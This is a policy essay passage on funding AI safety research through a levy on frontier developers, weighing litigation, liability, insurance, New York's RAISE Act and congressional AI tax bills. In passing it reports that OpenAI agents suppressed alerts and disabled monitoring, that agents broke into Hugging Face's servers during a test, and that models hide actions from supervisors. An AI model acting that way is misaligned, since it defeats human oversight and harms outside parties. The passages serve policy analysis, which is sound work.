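Cigarette makers hid their laboratory results, and plaintiffs needed decades to obtain them. OpenAI has published some of its results on its website, and Bonta cites two of them in his complaint, Boone reports. In October 2026 the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

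This openness could make a lawsuit against an AI company harder to win. Unlike the cigarette makers, a company that publishes its bad results can say it hid nothing. Its reports might even protect it in court, as the warnings on cigarette packs protected the cigarette makers.

OpenAI's publications probably weaken claims of fraud against it but strengthen claims of negligence and nuisance. Smokers who sued in the 1950s lost because they could not prove what the manufacturers knew, while plaintiffs suing OpenAI could largely prove what it knew from its own publications. A published warning is also no defense against claims by outsiders like Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

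The companies don't publish everything, either. AI Frontiers argues that a fairly open research community has become much more secretive since 2020. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with his office. If OpenAI did withhold important incidents, a jury could judge selective publication more harshly than silence, because people would have had reason to think they knew the full story.

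Legislators considering a levy can read published findings without waiting for a lawsuit to uncover them. But politicians gave up tobacco money after courts exposed the industry's secrets, and a technical report that a company released voluntarily is unlikely to cause as much scandal.

The openness may also not last. When plaintiffs quote a company's safety research in court, its lawyers have a reason to recommend publishing less of it. AI Frontiers suggests requiring developers to document risky behavior in their models and how they respond to it, which would leave less of that decision to the lawyers.

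### Disasters that leave no plaintiff

Smoking killed people one at a time, over decades, so researchers could count the deaths and compare smokers with nonsmokers. An AI catastrophe might come without a series of smaller deaths to count. In that case, years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls below 5 percent, the usual statistical threshold, only if *p* is above about 26 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks higher than that.

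Lawsuits have the same weakness. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and even a much smaller one could cost more than the responsible company owned. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court awards its victims. A company's ability to pay can also shrink quickly. Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, but in December 2026 its platform sold for just over $32 million at a bankruptcy auction, subject to court approval. OpenAI is far richer, but the disasters people fear would also be far larger than anything Character.AI has been accused of.

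Requiring proof of harm for risks like these means funding the research after the event it was supposed to prevent. AI Frontiers quotes S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company was concealing evidence about smoking. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The word "always" is too strong, since the proof about smoking eventually supported the states' lawsuits. But researchers had decades of data on smokers' deaths, and they might not have that much data on an AI catastrophe.

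One reply is that events short of catastrophe can also be evidence. Engineers learn about plane crashes from near misses, and toxicologists learn about poisons from animal studies. DuPont agreed to pay for research on C8 when the main evidence came from animal studies and its own files. By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face attack and the more than 80 reported losses of control are evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their agents. Laboratory tests can add to this evidence, for example by showing that a model hides its actions from the people supervising it.

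We should take this reply seriously, but nobody has a method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from an incident in which an agent breaks into a company's servers, although toxicologists know roughly how to estimate a dose that might harm people from one that harms rats. Reasonable people can look at the same incident and disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand. The incidents can show that the problem is real and worth studying, which is all that New York's regulator needed to order research on power lines, but they can't show how much a legislature should spend.

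Another worry is that lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may lead to money for age checks, crisis hotlines and studies of adolescent mental health. Those uses may be worthwhile, but they are not alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The Meta settlement is a discouraging precedent because it reserved nothing for research.

This objection would have been nearly decisive a year earlier, because nearly all the lawsuits concerned users' mental health, but it is weaker now. According to Bernard and Hendrix, California's suit is about losing control of AI agents, and Iowa included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them. The eight states also complain that OpenAI broke its promise to devote more computing power to safety research, so the amount of such research is already an issue in court. Most of the states' examples are still about chatbots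 and children. If these suits end in settlements, alignment research will probably get money only if an attorney general asks for it.

### Liability before a disaster

Some legal scholars want to change liability law so that companies pay for catastrophic risk in advance. Under the simplest proposal, developers would be strictly liable for harm caused by frontier AI, just as a company using explosives must pay for the damage it causes even if it was careful. Plaintiffs would no longer have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, which is hard to establish in such a new field. But strict liability still requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, so by itself it does not address the worst disasters.

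Gabriel Weil's proposal, which he explains in the AXRP episode, addresses this with punitive damages. A court would charge a company that caused a small accident for the larger, uninsurable one it had risked. If the conduct had a probability *P* of causing a catastrophe that would cost *L*, and a probability *q* of causing a smaller accident that ends up in court, the right punitive award in the smaller case is

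*D* = (*P* × *L*) ÷ *q*

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion. If the release also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident, a court should award $20 billion for that accident, so that the company's expected damages are also $1 billion. A company that expects this has a financial reason to spend up to about $1 billion on avoiding the catastrophe, even though nobody could ever collect damages for the catastrophe itself.

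This method would require a court to estimate *P*, which experts disagree about enormously. Existing law would also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a $20 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. The method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, so a company whose model caused no harm before a catastrophe would never pay these damages.

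Compulsory insurance comes closer to a levy, because companies would have to pay premiums before anything went wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) bases the case for it on the idea that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this would help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Hugging Face could not discipline OpenAI the way customers can discipline the maker of a chatbot that gives bad advice, by no longer using it.

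Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and it means that a badly designed insurance requirement could increase risk. Critics point to insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to fill in checklists and hide information. In response, Trout proposes a narrow requirement that a few large developers buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialized insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

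Insurers sometimes pay for safety research, but competing insurers may not pay for enough to make a levy unnecessary. Research is expensive at the start, and its results help everyone, including competitors who paid nothing. Trout gives this as one reason AI companies spend too little on safety research. Competing insurers would have the same problem, and one advantage of a single insurer is that it would not.

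Even a single insurer would probably spend too little on basic research, because it saves money only on losses it covers. Suppose a $50 million research program would lower the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. This is worth $100 million a year to society. But if the insurer's policies pay out at most $10 billion, the program saves it only $1 million a year, and it would need 50 years to recover the cost. The insurer would do better to spend on inspections and on research into smaller, more frequent accidents.

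Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the insurer to spend part of its premiums on independent research, which would in effect be a levy that the insurer collects. But they would first have to pass a law making the insurance compulsory, just as they would have to pass a levy, because Trout does not expect a suitable insurer to appear without that requirement.

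## Whether an AI research levy could pass now

New York has already passed a law that charges AI companies over the risk of disasters that have not happened. From January 1, 2027, the largest frontier developers will have to fund a state office that oversees them, but the money will cover administration, not research. In Congress, the main proposals to tax AI companies would spend the proceeds on jobs, benefits or dividends. Many politicians are willing to charge AI companies, but few have proposed spending the money on safety research.

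### New York's charge on AI developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The charge applies to "large frontier developers". Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company is one if it meets two tests:

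- It has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the state's costs. Gambling companies in Britain must also pay as a condition of doing business.

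The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the Department of Financial Services to divide the cost of administering the act among the developers "in pro rata shares", but the section doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the cost were $10 million a year and one of five paying developers earned half of the group's revenue, that developer would owe $2 million under equal shares and $5 million under shares based on revenue. The office administering the act can write rules to implement it, and may use them to specify how the shares are calculated.

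The act also limits what the money can pay for. The office will collect reports of serious incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours, and regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. From 2028, it must also report to the governor and legislature every year. Its listed duties do not include giving research grants.

The RAISE Act's charge is compelled funding, and it came before any catastrophe. The legislature justified the act by citing "concern" that advanced AI systems could have dangerous capabilities, and Hochul signed the final version two months before any state sued OpenAI. Families had already sued AI companies over suicides, but those cases did not involve the mass deaths and billion-dollar losses that the act is meant to prevent. New York acted on suspicion, as its regulator did with power lines in 1978, but this time the money pays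 for a regulator's work instead of outside scientists. Because the charge is a user fee, it can't refute the claim that research funding only follows harm, but it does show that a legislature can charge frontier developers before a disaster.

A short amendment would turn the fee into a research levy. If legislators added research grants to the office's duties, the grants would become part of the cost of administering the act, and developers would owe their shares of it. The FDA's tobacco fees already work somewhat like this. The office could propose the amendment in its annual report, which must include any changes to the RAISE Act that it recommends. California would need a larger change, because its similar law, according to Davis Polk (2026), does not require these disclosure statements.

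### What Congress would do with the money

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026. The table compares them with a voluntary scheme that would pay for safety work.

| Proposal | What companies would pay | Main uses | Share announced for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's token tax | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Creating jobs | None |
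| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" | Job programs and unemployment benefits | None |
| Sanders's stock tax | Half of the company's shares, once | Dividends, education, health care and housing | None |
| Wyden's data center tax | A share of data center operators' receipts | Undecided, with priority for people AI hurts economically | None |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centers | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure | None |
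| Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, voluntarily | Independent assessments of AI models | All, for assessments |

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on August 6 (U.S. Congress, 2026). A company would owe either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, including certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger (PolicyRisk, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and developers often charge for them by the million. Casar said in a New York Times interview, excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that having two calculations would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

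The token calculation would matter most for companies that give a lot away. It would produce the larger tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A company with $50 billion in AI revenue that processed $60 billion worth of tokens would owe $1.5 billion based on its revenue, because the token calculation would produce only $1.2 billion.

All of the tax would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists scientific research among the eligible fields. A university could perhaps use a grant to hire safety researchers, but it would compete with child care, housing and infrastructure projects, and the administration would judge the grant partly by the jobs it created. The bill would also authorize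 $20 million a year through 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work. An agency the companies don't control would then be researching a harm from AI, but its research would not help anyone build a safer model.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. Its three taxes would finance a fund for job programs, help for small businesses, and unemployment benefits worth at least 75 percent of a worker's wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation that it would later repay. One of its stated purposes is to reduce harms from the adoption of AI, which might be broad enough to include safety research. But the bill's programs are about work, and so is most of the research in Kelly's earlier plan, *AI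 for America*, which includes mapping the skills people will need.

Kelly's tax on AI use also relies on file size, which is a poor measure of computation. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes holds well over a thousand words of plain text, while a single picture can take up 2 megabytes, or 200 units. A model might work for an hour on a mathematical problem and produce a one-line answer.

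A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay in shares. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* cites his estimate that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion. Even a tiny earmark for research would matter. If Congress spent 1 percent of the fund each year and gave research 0.5 percent of that spending, researchers would get $350 million a year.

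Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon is the only one of the five who left open how the money would be spent. In his August paper, he invited suggestions for using the proceeds of a tax on data center operators, though he said helping people hurt by AI's economic effects should be a priority. Research advocates can influence a proposal at this stage more easily than they can take money from a program that already has supporters.

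Some technology executives also favor AI taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI models, according to Allwork.Space. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because he thinks the current tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. The founder of DuckDuckGo, a search company, said the company would pay a 10 percent token tax. The executives are mainly responding to job losses, and their suggestions don't bind their companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when asked whether they supported the proposed taxes.

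Jobs get the money partly because they have more organized support. Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, back Rep. Greg Casar's bill, according to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Safety researchers are a small profession with no organization of that size. Most voters can also picture losing a job more easily than they can picture the benefits of alignment research.

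### What a levy would raise

A research levy raises

research money = revenue × rate × research share

The table applies three designs to $50 billion of yearly AI revenue.

| Design | Total charge | Money for research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, all for research | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1.1%, one fifth for research (Britain's rate for online gambling) | $550 million | $110 million |
| 3%, one twentieth for research (Casar's revenue rate, California's 1988 tobacco share) | $1.5 billion | $75 million |

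The first design would raise about 12 percent of the estimated $409 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, and the second about 27 percent. On the British terms, taxable revenue would have to reach about $186 billion for the research share to match that one donor's giving. Still, $50 million a year that neither donors nor companies could cut off would be valuable, and the amount would grow with the industry's sales.

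The British design would cost companies eleven times as much as the 0.1 percent charge but raise only 2.2 times as much for research, so a company that had to accept one of them would much prefer the small charge. But the $440 million the British design would raise for other purposes could win over unions, schools and state governments, which would have no reason to campaign for a levy that paid only scientists. A compromise would be to add the small charge to a larger tax. Raising Casar's revenue rate from 3 percent to 3.1 percent and reserving the difference for research would produce the same $50 million.

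### Would a levy hurt the industry or its customers?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they do not make a profit. A levy on profits would therefore collect nothing from some of the most important frontier developers. A levy on revenue would collect money immediately, but critics can object that it makes an unprofitable company's losses worse. If a company has $50 billion in revenue and spends $60 billion, a 1.1 percent levy increases its loss by 5.5 percent. A 0.1 percent levy increases the loss by only 0.5 percent, which is hard to describe as a threat to the company.

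Companies might pass the cost of a levy to their customers. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that a tax meant to slow AI down needs a different rate from one meant to raise money, because the more a tax discourages AI use, the less there is to tax. A research levy is meant only to raise money, so a low rate suits it. At 0.1 percent, passing on the whole levy would add 2 cents to a $20 monthly subscription.

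Brookings' *The future of tax policy* recommends taxing only final users, since a tax on sales between businesses can build up as a product passes from one company to the next. If a developer sells a software company access to its model, and the software company uses it to sell an AI service to a hospital, a levy on both sales would tax the same AI twice. Restricting the levy to frontier developers would avoid most of this, because the software company wouldn't owe anything.

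Foreign competition is probably the objection with the most political force. The defense technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, called a token tax a tax on American companies that makes foreign models more attractive. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would make the United States less competitive. A levy on sales to American customers could apply to foreign developers too. It would be harder to collect from a business that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, because there may be no sale to tax. But a business that spends $1 million a year on AI would save only $1,000 by avoiding a 0.1 percent levy, much less than it would cost to switch. The objection is more serious at 3 percent, when the business would save $30,000.

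The newsletter also reports that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. A fixed charge per token would soon be larger than the price. If a million tokens cost $10 and the charge is 10 cents, the charge is 1 percent of the price. After a 200-fold fall, the tokens would cost 5 cents and the charge would be 200 percent of the price. A levy set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, and legislators would not have to define a token.

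These replies are convincing for a small levy, but they may not persuade the industry. A company can reasonably worry that once Congress has set up a system to collect a 0.1 percent levy, a later Congress will raise the rate. Cigarette makers listed California's research program as a trouble spot when it received only 1.25 cents a pack.

### Polls, the new Congress and the president

Polls suggest that an AI tax would be popular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, with the money going to workers. The second survey came from an advocacy group, Working Families Power, and Ramzanali has spoken in favor of Casar's bill. More importantly, neither result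 is about research, and voters who support taxing companies that lay people off might not care whether universities get grants.

When Sanders released his bill in June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will remove that obstacle when they take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

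The 2026 bills will expire when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills had little support the first time. As of late September, Kelly's and Sanders's had no co-sponsors, and Casar's had three. The election changed who decides which bills get a vote, but Roll Call reported that Democrats had not agreed on a single plan for AI's safety or its economic effects.

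Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a budget bill that changes taxes and spending can pass with a simple majority. A charge on AI revenue that pays for research grants could fit into such a bill. The president could still veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, which would almost certainly require Republican votes.

Trump's position is mixed. In June he said he would meet AI companies to discuss the government taking stakes in them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, so he doesn't object to every arrangement that gives the public part of their value. In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according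 to Bloomberg. A research levy doesn't tell companies how to build or sell models, so it isn't regulation in the usual sense. That might make it easier for him to accept, but nothing he has said suggests he wants one.

He does want to limit state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his policy framework calls on Congress to override them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm thinks the RAISE Act could be a prime target. An order to federal agencies can't repeal a state law, so New York's charge will take effect unless a court or Congress stops it.

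AI companies also have reason to want one federal law, since each new state law adds reports to file and deadlines to meet. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. This makes a bargain possible in 2027, in which Congress would replace state safety laws with a national one and charge developers for research in return. Companies would get uniform rules, the president would get the limits on states that he has asked for, and Democrats would get the levy. The bargain could still fail, as the 1997 tobacco deal did, if either side thought it could do better by waiting.

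Overriding state safety laws is not mainly a budget matter, so this half of the bargain would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. A national law could also abolish New York's charge immediately in exchange for a levy that a later Congress could repeal. Democrats could guard against this by making the limits on states end if the levy does.

States can pass a levy without the president's approval. New York could amend the RAISE Act, and California voters could pass a tax by ballot initiative, as they did for cigarettes in 1988. A federal law or a court challenge could still overturn a state levy. But within the next two years, a state research levy looks considerably more likely than a federal one. The most likely federal version is a tax mainly meant to help workers, with a small share going to research.

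Andrew Lautz, a tax policy analyst, told CPA Practice Advisor that Congress might become more interested if young people across the country struggled to find work because of AI, or if AI companies became very profitable. Only the first condition resembles the tobacco argument, because it makes action depend on visible harm.

### A levy that rises after an incident

Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on a levy that starts small and rises automatically if something goes wrong. Casar's bill does this by tying its tax rates to unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work. The rates are lowest while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and increase as it rises above that. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who spoke in favor of the bill, said the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses turned out to be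 wrong.

A research levy might charge 0.1 percent of revenue at first and 1.1 percent for five years after a serious AI incident. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the increase would cost $500 million a year. If the company thought the chance of an incident was 2 percent a year, the provision would add about $10 million to its expected costs in the first year. At 20 percent, it would add $100 million. A company that considers serious incidents unlikely should therefore expect this levy to cost it little, while people who expect an incident would get a commitment to substantial research funding after one.

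The closest precedent is the oil spill tax, which Congress needed a second vote to activate after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. An automatic trigger would remove the need for a second vote, so companies would have to campaign to stop the increase instead of simply blocking a bill.

The RAISE Act already contains a definition that legislators could use as a trigger. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

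- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The act defines such risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

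The Hugging Face attack, which began in an OpenAI test, shows how hard this definition would be to apply. There seem to be no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, so the attack would probably count only if it fit the fourth description. Someone would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just got past its controls, whether the test was designed to provoke such behavior, and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have good reason to dispute every point, because $500 million a year would be at stake.

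Casar's bill relies on an unemployment rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month, which AI companies can't easily influence. No comparable official statistic exists for AI incidents, so someone would have to decide when they trigger the levy. A court would be independent but could take years. A regulator such as New York's new office would be faster, but elected officials could pressure it, and under the RAISE Act it depends heavily on developers to report their own incidents. A standing panel of scientists with a deadline of perhaps 90 days might be the best choice, provided that the companies could not appoint its members and that it could demand records.

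Whoever decides, a trigger gives companies a reason to hide incidents. The RAISE Act's penalty for failing to report one is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that could avoid a $500 million charge by staying silent would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught a year later. If *S* is what a company saves by hiding an incident and *q* is the chance that someone finds out, the penalty *F*, including any unpaid levy, must satisfy

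*F* > *S* ÷ *q*

If *S* is $500 million and *q* is one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. Rewards and legal protection for employees who report incidents would raise *q*, so a smaller penalty would be enough. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk.

Legislators would also have to decide whether an incident raises the rate for the responsible company or for all companies. If only the responsible company pays more, it has equally strong reasons to prevent incidents and to conceal them. If everyone pays more, careful companies subsidize careless ones, and competitors who learn of an incident have a reason to keep quiet. Charging everyone a little more and the responsible company much more would be a reasonable compromise, since research into a new kind of failure helps the whole industry.

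The levy could also be suspended or repealed after the trigger had worked. Casar's bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. If a research levy had the same clause, a major AI disaster could raise the rate and also give the government grounds to suspend the levy. Companies could lobby for repeal during quiet years, when few voters would notice.

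The worst failure would be if the first qualifying incident were the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent. The 0.1 percent charge protects against this because it applies from the start. It would pay for some research before anything went wrong and ensure that trained researchers and a working grant program were already in place when the larger sums arrived.
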